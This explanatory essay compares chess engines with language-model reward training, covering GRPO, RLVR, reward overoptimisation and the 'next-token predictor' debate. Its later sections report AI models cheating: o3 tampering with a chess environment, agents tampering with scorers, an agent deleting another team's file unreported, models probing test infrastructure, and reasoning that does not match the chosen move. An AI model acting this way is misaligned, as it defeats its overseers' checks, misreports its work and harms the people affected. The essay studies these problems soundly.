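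The team compared two rewards. The *sparse* reward was 1 if the model named the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The *dense* reward was the largest ChessBench network's estimate of the chosen move's expected result, between 0 and 1. Suppose that a model answers four times in the invented position where C is the best move, and names A twice and B twice. With the sparse reward, all four answers score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the dense reward, each A scores 0.45 and each B scores 0.50. GRPO then gives the B answers an advantage of +1 and the A answers −1, so the model learns to prefer B to A even though it hasn't yet found C.

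The dense reward usually worked better, and the sparse one failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama. Training with the dense reward also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions. But every model levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles or fewer. GPT-3.5 had solved 66.5% of the puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' test just by continuing game records.

Before the reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 solutions written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The models wrote much fuller analyses, but they stopped improving at about the same level as they had without this fine-tuning, and Llama ended up worse.

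Hwang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included too little chess, and that reinforcement learning could not make up for it. They tested the original models on writing the position that results from one to five given moves, and every model scored 0%. On a second test, choosing the better of two moves, the best model scored 53.7%, barely above guessing. The first test is harsh because one wrong character in the notation makes the answer wrong, so a score of 0% doesn't rule out some knowledge of how pieces move. The results show only that poor chess knowledge and the plateau occurred together. Finding out whether one caused the other would require teaching a model chess first and then applying the same kind of reward.

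### Written reasoning that does not match the move

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) came close to that experiment in *Reasoning Through Chess*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on chess data, then trained it with a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The model had to name a good move without seeing a list of legal ones, pick the best or worst of five moves, and list the legal moves of a piece.

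They compared two main kinds of fine-tuning data. In the first, the model sees a position and answers at once with Stockfish's best move, which is behavioural cloning. In the second, it writes the best sequence of four to six half-moves and then how much the evaluation changes by the end. Each of the larger runs mixed in some other chess data. These are the results before and after reinforcement learning:

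| Fine-tuning data | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves | Best of five moves found | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 55% to 98% | 0.62 to 0.82 | 29% to 60% | 5.7 to 2.2 |
| Sequences of moves | 52% to 93% | 0.60 to 0.75 | 28% to 57% | 5.7 to 5.3 |
| Best moves, then sequences | 54% to 98% | 0.58 to 0.83 | 31% to 62% | 5.8 to 5.3 |

Ranks run from 0 for the worst legal move in the position to 1 for the best. Training on best moves led to stronger moves than training on sequences, and training on both was slightly better. Each test had 400 questions, so the gap between 60% and 57% could be due to chance, but the gap in rank is larger.

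The last column is a score out of 10 from another language model, gpt-oss-120b. It averages ratings of the reasoning's effectiveness, efficiency and agreement with the final answer. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on best moves often played a different move from the one its reasoning supported, and the move it played was usually good. Longer answers did not explain its improvement.

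Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model may have chosen a move before it started writing. Fine-tuning had trained it to go from a position to a move in one step. The reward then depended only on the final answer, so nothing in training required the written reasoning to agree with the move. A model like this works much like a searchless chess network that also produces a commentary, and the commentary would mislead a reader about how the model chose its move.

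In the larger runs, fine-tuning on sequences of moves seems to have kept the model's reasoning connected to its answer, perhaps because it taught the model what happens after a move and how good the result is. But in runs with a quarter of the fine-tuning data or less, the score fell from 5.0 to 2.4 for sequences alone and from 5.6 to 3.5 for sequences mixed with other data, so the kind of data can't be the whole explanation.

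The rise in legal moves and in rank shows that reward can greatly improve a small model that has first been trained on chess, as Hwang and colleagues would expect. But the improvement also depends on the training material. In one of the smaller runs, the model was first trained on simple questions about the board, such as whether one piece can capture another. After reinforcement learning, its moves had an average rank of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for a model fine-tuned on best moves, so the board questions evidently helped its play less than examples of good moves would have.

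A model could also safely earn some reward by playing trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook, because these are usually legal. When the team trained a model only on naming a move, 55% of its choices after reinforcement learning were trivial. Its share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but their average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Training on several tasks made trivial moves less common, and they made up 12 to 25% of moves at the end of the larger runs.

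Even the best of these models played poorly in full games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues blame the training positions, which came mostly from the middle and end of games and left the model weak in the opening.

### A value for every legal move

Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind put the evaluation in the text itself. Their model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as the company's Gemini models, but it was trained only on game data and cannot hold a conversation. The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions with 54.3 billion action-values, over three times as many as in ChessBench. The training data also covered Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex.

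Given a position, the model writes a list of legal moves, each followed by one of 64 tokens that stand for ranges of expected results. The moves are in random order so that the model evaluates each one separately and can go back to one it has skipped. It is trained by ordinary next-token prediction on such lists, with values from Stockfish. The program then plays the move with the highest value. The model can therefore be trained as a next-token predictor and still be used to choose moves by value, because the tokens it predicts include the values.

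The model can also write the position that follows a move. It did this correctly in at least 99.6% of cases, even for random positions that could never arise in a game. This lets it run a search without a chess program to supply the rules.

In *external search*, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's and calls the model once for each new position. AlphaZero's network learns move probabilities separately from values, but here the program calculates them from the values. It divides 95% of the probability among the top five moves by applying a temperature to their values, and spreads the other 5% over all legal moves. At a temperature of 0.1, expected results of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70 for A, B and C become probabilities of about 8%, 12% and 80%.

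| Simulations per move | Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not reported |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

Search raised ratings by as much as 286 points but required more computation. The Stockfish versions in the same tournament had two seconds per search, so the ratings come from games in which the players had different amounts of time.

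In *internal search*, the model does the search itself, without an outside program. The team fine-tuned it on search trees written out as text, with values from Stockfish. The model first lists the values of all moves, then writes out the positions after the most promising ones, evaluates the replies, and works backwards by minimax to choose a move. The prompt sets how many moves to examine and how deeply, and the model produced a tree of the right shape 99.6% of the time. Its rating rose as the trees got larger.

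In one example, the model first ranked the wrong move highest, then found the only winning move through its written search. The text seems to have changed the choice, unlike the commentary of the model trained on best moves. The example is hand-picked, but the higher ratings with larger trees also suggest that the written search affects the choice.

Imitating written searches does not always work. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on alpha-beta searches written out in words. After reinforcement learning, its moves had an average rank of only 0.53, and its reasoning score fell to 2.3. The researchers think the text had too many stock phrases and too few moves and values. DeepMind's model also had a great advantage because it could value positions accurately before it learned to search.

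### Queen and the Leela network inside it

In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) took the evaluation from an existing chess network. Their system, Queen, joins a Leela network to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters. Leela's network processes the position, and added connections give the language model access to that network's internal numbers for each of the 64 squares during writing. The language model does not receive Leela's move probabilities or values directly.

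The Princeton team first trained the connections with questions about the position, such as where a piece stands or which captures will be possible after several given moves. Queen then learned to write analyses by imitating about 8,400 examples from GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. At this point it had a rating of 1782. Seven rounds of further training followed, each with these steps:

1. Queen names three promising moves in a position and writes an analysis of the position after each one. If Stockfish finds a serious error in one of these analyses, the procedure starts again from the position that Queen misjudged.
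2. A second language model merges the three analyses into one. It must recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation.
3. The team compares the merged analysis with Queen's original one, at the first move where their main lines differ. If Stockfish rates the new move higher, the merged text becomes a training example.

This is a one-move minimax search in words. Like AlphaZero, Queen learns to predict the result of its own search. The team trained Queen with next-token prediction on selected texts, as in rejection fine-tuning, and Stockfish did much of the selecting. Stockfish also replaced one of Queen's three candidate moves when all three were poor.

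Queen's rating rose to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in Lichess blitz. Each rating is based on only 32 games, so the margin of error is roughly 100 points or more.

The Leela network alone rates 2987. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) contrasts Queen's 2697 with the 514 of a version without Leela. That contrast exaggerates Leela's share, because Bhaskar and colleagues tested the version without Leela before the seven rounds of improvement. The right comparison is with 1782:

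| Version, before the seven rounds | Elo | Puzzles with a sound first move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela and the questions about the board | 1782 | 73.9% |
| A written list of the pieces instead of Leela | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela, without the questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The 514 rating is not precise either. C1-4B, another chess-trained language model, lost all 32 of its games and got the same rating, so 514 appears to be the rating this test gives any player that loses every game.

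The table still indicates that Leela's processing supplies much of the judgement about moves. The written list contains the same facts about the board as Leela's input, and the language model was trained on the same lessons in both cases, but with the list it lacked Leela's processing of those facts. The last row shows that the language model also has to learn to interpret the result of that processing.

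After that, it is harder to determine what Leela and the language model each contribute. The seven rounds added 915 points, which could come from better reading of Leela's numbers or from better judgement in the language model. To check whether Queen simply repeats Leela's choice, the team tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. So Queen doesn't just copy Leela, but when several moves are about equally good, a different choice is little evidence of whether Leela or the language model evaluated them.

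Another result suggests that Queen's first move depends less on its written analysis than the explanations imply. In 1,000 puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro. But its whole predicted line was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time, barely ahead of Gemini's 66.9%. Queen's advantage is mostly in the first move, which Leela's network can help with most directly. Researchers could test this more directly by changing Leela's internal numbers, as they have done with Leela itself, while leaving the text unchanged.

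Queen's explanations are also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave itself 3.61. A model may favour its own writing, but GPT-5.6-Sol also scored Gemini higher than Queen, at 3.30. Queen's typical errors with concepts include calling a move a fork when it doesn't attack two pieces. The training rounds check moves and evaluations against Stockfish but don't check whether concepts are used correctly.

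### General-purpose models in 2026

Bhaskar and colleagues also rated three general-purpose models in October 2026, each with a high setting for reasoning. The engines they played against give a sense of the scale:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited to 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 |
| Maia network for players rated 2200 | 2037 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 |

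Gemini and Sol each played 32 games, too few to be sure which is stronger. Both are far stronger than GPT-3.5 was, though ratings from different tests are only roughly comparable. Both are also well below even a severely restricted Stockfish. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, published when Google launched Game Arena, a site where AI models compete at games, said that specialised engines would beat every leading language model. That was still true of these three.

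Illegal moves used to be the main obstacle. Without a list of legal moves, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 named a legal move in only 8% of Dionisopoulos and colleagues' test positions. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 42% and gpt-oss-120b in 94%. At an exhibition in August 2025, leading reasoning models still made illegal moves and simple blunders. By October 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol's first move was sound in 86.8% of ordinary positions and Gemini-3.1-Pro's in 89.0%, so few of their first moves in those positions could have been illegal.

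In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters until its performance approached that of much larger reasoning models.

These ratings don't show which stage of training made the general-purpose models better at chess, or how they choose their moves. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard, and cites their written thoughts about mobility, pawn structure and king safety as evidence of strategic reasoning. Shannon's formula used the same kinds of features. But a model can play a move that doesn't follow from its written thoughts, so the thoughts would be good evidence only if changing them also changed the move.

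## Where the comparison with chess holds and where it fails

McGoldrick's argument rests on training, which may seem a better guide to how a model chose a move if its written thoughts are a poor one. McGoldrick calls the phrase "next-token predictor" incomplete, though not strictly wrong. In pretraining, the correct answer at every point in the text is the token that came next. In RLVR, the model writes the text itself, so it has no true next token to predict and is scored only on its finished answer.

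Critics reply that the model still takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is what machine-learning researchers ordinarily mean by a prediction. They add that pretraining still shapes most of what the model writes. A reader made both points in response to the journalist Kelsey Piper's article attacking the phrase, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). The reader argued that later training shifts the probabilities, but almost all the information in the model comes from pretraining.

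Piper compares chatbots with GPT-2, which had only been pretrained. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with made-up details of that president's career. Chatbots answer the question, and can do so in verse if the user wants. Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots comes from the training that follows pretraining.

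That claim is too strong. GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper says, so some of the contrast comes from its weakness rather than its stage of training. A model also doesn't need reward training to answer a question instead of continuing it. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls being amazed at how quickly a pretrained model becomes an assistant when developers fine-tune it on text that looks like conversations. This fine-tuning is still next-token prediction or, in the terms used for chess, behavioural cloning of a helpful assistant.

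The critics' claim about pretraining has better support, but it proves less than they suggest. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' mixture of two models, the base model supplied about 96% of the tokens, but the 4% from the other model brought most of the gain from reward training. The share of tokens from each model is therefore not a measure of which kind of training matters more. Similarly, a chess player can copy a grandmaster for most of a game but win because of one move of their own.

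### What would make a prediction wrong

Part of the dispute is about the word "prediction", which we can make more precise by asking what would count as a mistake. If Maia gives certain moves a probability of 30%, anyone can check whether people play them about 30% of the time. The same check works for a pretrained language model and ordinary text. After RLVR, a 30% probability is no longer a forecast of what any person wrote. Comparing it with the model's own output can't reveal a mistake, because the program draws its tokens from those probabilities.

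By this standard, McGoldrick is right about the part of a model's behaviour that reward has reshaped. But a KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its earlier predictions, so some of its probabilities remain forecasts of human text. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 are fully predictors, although they predict the writing of a reward-trained model. AlphaZero's network is also a predictor, since it predicts which moves its own search will favour. We therefore learn little about how good a system's choices are from knowing that it is a predictor, unless we also know whose choices it predicts.

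Scott Alexander objects to the phrase for a different reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He distinguishes the task that shaped a system from what the system computes. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. On one theory of the brain, people also learn by predicting what their senses will report next, but we don't conclude that people are merely predictors of sensations.

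Alexander's language-model example is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Anthropic researchers found that the model represents quantities, such as the number of characters so far, as positions on spirals in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the spirals. The task was pure next-token prediction, but a description of the task does not reveal this method. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) draws the same distinction using a scheme from cognitive science, in which the problem a system has to solve and the process it uses to solve it are separate levels of explanation.

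The chess networks support this. Leela's network was trained only to predict visit counts and results, and it came to represent future moves. Karvonen's model came to represent the board after being trained only to predict the next character.

But the argument also counts against McGoldrick. If a training task does not determine what a system computes, replacing prediction with reward does not show that the computation has changed. Miłosz and colleagues' self-play mostly reordered moves that Leela's network already favoured, and it may have left the network's analysis of a position largely unchanged. Someone would have to examine the network before and after self-play to find out.

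### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, distinguishes imitation from reward more sharply than McGoldrick does. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that a model learns from text only what a person did in some situation. He says the model has no goal because nothing in pretraining makes one thing better to say than another, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that gets reward. When Patel suggests that predicting the next token is itself a goal, Sutton disagrees because predicting tokens does not influence which ones arrive.

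This is a fair description of Maia, which learned which moves people play and has no standard for judging a common blunder to be bad. It is harder to apply to a model trained further with RLVR. When Patel mentioned models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems, Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that these models "are in some way given that goal". Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. Still, his answer concedes most of what McGoldrick needs, because RLVR commonly uses mathematical problems.

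*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it absurd to say that language models have no goals. A commenter points out that developers train reasoning models to reach a correct result, not to predict human reasoning. This answers Sutton for reward-trained models, but not for models that are only pretrained.

Sutton also claimed that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Chess gives some evidence against this, because a game record contains both the moves and their consequences. Allie learned from human games alone to forecast results about as well as Stockfish did. A model can learn about consequences from text that records them, though it cannot run its own experiments.

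Patel argued that imitation is a useful place to start because it lets a model get some answers right, after which training on results can take over, as it did with AlphaGo. Karpathy makes a similar case by comparing models with animals, which don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run within minutes of its birth without having learned to by trial and error. Karpathy calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" that brings a model to the point where reinforcement learning can work. At OpenAI, Karpathy had earlier tried to build agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without a pretrained language model, such agents found reward too rarely to learn.

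Sutton is more open to this in a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, and that AlphaZero's success without human games "could have gone either way". His main objection is now that a language model's weights never change while people use it. AlphaZero didn't learn during its match against Stockfish either, but it didn't need to, because the rules of chess stay the same and what it had learned in training still applied. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the world a system works in differs from the one it trained in.

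### Exact rules against an open world

A chess program can work out exactly what any move does to the board, so AlphaZero could play millions of training games without an outside opponent. A language model's choice of token has an equally exact effect on the text, because the token is added to the end. But the model can't calculate how a user will reply or what a web page will do.

Mathematics and programming come closest to chess. A proof checker always gives the same result for the same proof, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. For other kinds of work, companies have to build the practice environments. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that make them for individual skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. AlphaZero needed only one simulator for chess, which the rules of the game already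 specified.

Sutton and Javed, who co-founded a company to build systems that learn continually, argue that this approach cannot keep up. They say the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, partly because it contains other minds. When the interviewer noted that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers still had to find and correct the places where the simulation differed from real roads.

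This example shows that a simulator can be useful without being exact. Even in games, MuZero searches with a learned model of its environment, and DeepMind's text model could search through positions it wrote out itself. But the example also shows that a system can learn something false about the world it will work in from a mistake in its practice environment. AlphaZero did not face this risk because its simulator was the game itself.

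### One score for thousands of tokens

A chess program can evaluate each move separately, but GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including those in mistakes made on the way to a correct result.

A rough calculation shows how little information the reward provides per token. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on contest problems, so each token's share would be about 0.0001 bits. A win, draw or loss in chess carries at most 1.58 bits. Divided over 80 moves, that is about 0.02 bits per move, more than 170 times as much.

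This is a difference of degree, because AlphaGo's reward training also gave every move in a game the same score and still made the network much stronger. Karpathy's complaint is fair about a single answer, but over many answers the accidental rewards and penalties tend to average out.

The better chess methods avoid the problem. AlphaZero's search gives the network a separate target for every position, and Miłosz and colleagues' method calculates an advantage for every move. Both depend on judging unfinished games well. Language-model developers would like to judge unfinished answers too, but Karpathy says it isn't obvious how to assign partial credit automatically, and DeepSeek had the same difficulty with its process reward models. In this respect, language-model training is like AlphaGo's reward training rather than AlphaZero's training.

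### A value at the moment of choice

McGoldrick's idealised engine chooses by comparing values, while a language model after RLVR normally has only its probabilities to choose with. The language model's closest counterparts are therefore AlphaGo's reward-trained copy and the Leela network after self-play, not the evaluator.

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the value output was nearly always higher for the winning move than for the move the network played. A model that only follows its policy can't benefit from a better estimate elsewhere in the network.

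A program that chooses by comparing numbers can also change its goal without new training. Leela's search can use the predicted length of the game to prefer the shorter of two wins. Users can redirect a language model with instructions, but these work by changing which outputs are probable, more like the rating token that makes Allie play like a stronger or weaker person.

A reasoning model can write out several options and judge them before it answers, as DeepMind's chess model did with its search trees. This brings it closer to an evaluator only if the comparisons determine its answer. In the model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained on best moves, the comparisons often did not.

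### A start from nothing or from human text

AlphaZero could begin with random weights because even games of random legal moves end, and some end in a win. A language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce. If it chose among 50,000 possible tokens at random, the probability of writing one particular ten-token answer would be about 1 in 10^47.

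Self-play has another advantage, which continues throughout training. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner doesn't win every game or lose every game for long. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability. At first the model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, and later it may pass every attempt at an easy one. With GRPO, the model learns nothing in either case.

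For these reasons, RLVR usually starts from a model of human text. This starting point limits what a short run can find, as in Leela's self-play, but a longer run can go beyond it, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's model did with its shortcuts. Karpathy, who is otherwise harshly critical of reinforcement learning, agrees that it can discover solutions a person might never think of.

### When the reward only stands for the goal

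The comparison fails most seriously in what the reward measures. In chess, the goal is to win, and the rules determine whether a player has won. In language model training, a preference score is only a proxy for whether people would find an answer good on reflection, and passing a test is only a proxy for whether a program works.

Suppose that, of the invented moves A, B and C, move C has a reward of 0.70 but a true expected result of 0.40. As the KL penalty weakens from β = 1 to β = 0.03, the reward of the best policy under that penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.70, while its true expected result falls from 0.46 to 0.40. Optimising the reward more strongly makes the policy worse here, and someone tracking only the reward would not detect the decline.

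Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They could not ask people to judge every answer, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

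They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

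Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. The α describes the early improvement, and the β describes how fast errors in the proxy eat into it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
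| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.80 |

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it acted much like stopping the training early. The experiment is limited because its gold standard was itself a model. It also predates the widespread use of RLVR, and its curves describe the reward models of that time.

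Karpathy describes an extreme case from a later project in which a language model judged mathematical solutions. The reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had never seen in training and rated as fully correct. Developers can add such strings to the judge's training, but Karpathy expects the retrained judge to have other weaknesses.

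Chess programs also optimise imperfect stand-ins for winning. A value network only estimates the result, and a search can favour positions that the network overrates. But self-play corrects these errors. If AlphaZero overrates a kind of position, it steers towards it, loses games, and learns a lower value from the results. A fixed reward model has no such source of correction. Training a chess network on a stand-in for winning can also make it play worse. The puzzle-trained version of Leela's network got better at puzzles but much worse at games.

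An automatic check is harder to fool than a judge, but an agent that can use a computer has more ways to fool it than an ordinary chess program, which can only make legal moves. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that when Palisade Research told language models to win a game against Stockfish, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of runs. Winning was exactly the goal in that experiment, so the problem came from the actions o3 could take besides making legal moves.

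The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), in which a security company tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
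| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

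These rates come from tests of finished models, so they don't prove that reward training caused the cheating. A model might also cheat because its training text describes people cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that the details of a model's training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the institute's tests of hacking skills, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The wide range in Gray Swan's results is consistent with the institute's conclusion. Leading models can evidently be useful agents and still cheat rarely, so training on reward doesn't have to produce a high rate of cheating.

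Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a language model can do. A chess engine's rating can be imprecise, but there is no doubt about which games it won. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The evaluator METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle, and the result ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

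### Whether choosing good moves means wanting to win

McGoldrick writes that the idealised engine "is trying to choose a move that wins". Philosophers have argued over such language for decades. In one of the best-known arguments, "Intentional Systems" (1971), Daniel Dennett asked how a person could predict the moves of a strong chess program. He argued that predicting them from the physics of the machine is hopeless, and that predicting them from the program is hardly better once the program is too complex for even its designers to follow. The best method, he argued, is to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will find the most reasonable move.

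Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and an intentional system is any system whose behaviour it predicts well. He justified the stance by its usefulness and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. A person can drop the stance when another method predicts better. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* extends the argument to language models and calls the stance the best tool available for explaining what they do.

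The method can tell some chess programs apart. Someone who assumes that Stockfish wants to win will usually predict its good moves correctly. The same assumption fails for the Maia network trained on players rated 1100, which plays their popular mistakes. It also failed for GPT-3.5 when it answered the Bongcloud with an equally bad king move. In both cases, it is more accurate to assume that the program continues the game as players in such games would. The useful positions for deciding which description fits are therefore those where the popular move is bad.

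Perhaps the strongest reply to Dennett is that good prediction doesn't show how a system works inside. Ned Block made this point in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) by imagining a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up stored replies. Shannon's dictionary of positions is a chess version. If it listed the best move for every position, we could predict its moves perfectly by taking the intentional stance, even though the dictionary would never compare two outcomes. Dennett could answer that nobody can build such a table and that he had promised only prediction. That would defend the stance but leave open whether anything inside the program corresponds to wanting to win.

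In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that, in common forms of reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the weights. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. An agent trained this way need not come to want reward, though many people had assumed it would. If the agent never thought about reward when it acted well, training can't strengthen such thoughts. It may end up with other aims, or with a collection of habits that earned reward in the past.

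Training made the winner's moves more probable in AlphaGo's reward-trained copy, but it did not require the network to represent winning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues' model learned to play trivial moves because they had earned it some reward. Alexander compares this kind of training with evolution, which gave people many desires that once helped their ancestors reproduce, although some people choose celibacy.

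Turner's argument is weaker for a program that estimates the reward and searches for moves that increase the estimate. AlphaZero, for example, explicitly compares the expected results of moves. It has no goals about chess between games, but within a game, "it selects moves in order to win" describes its procedure fairly literally. The argument applies best to systems whose values have been incorporated into a policy, including ordinary language models.

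The most serious objection to it concerns very capable models. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a model that understands its own training could work out what earns a high score and aim for that. A model with this aim would score well on every task, including those where the score and the intended goal differ, so training would tend to favour the aim over habits that work only sometimes. Unlike AlphaGo, language models have read a great deal about how developers train them. If Cotra is right, models might come to aim for reward after all, though only if they are able to think about it.

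Habits can explain much of why agents tamper with a scorer, even though the tampering looks like support for Cotra. A model that often passed tests in training by taking shortcuts could keep taking them without thinking about reward. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. They may have been honestly confused or making a false excuse, and answers like these can't show which.

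Kouremetis's experiment comes a little closer to a test. When the instructions forbade cheating, some models moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. An aim of passing by any available means would produce that change, unlike a fixed habit of searching the web. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but they also warned that cheating would count as failure, so a model that aimed only to pass had as much reason to comply as one that respected the rules. A better experiment would be to look for a representation of the expected score inside the model and alter it to see whether the model's choices change. Researchers have similarly altered the follow-up moves represented inside Leela's network.
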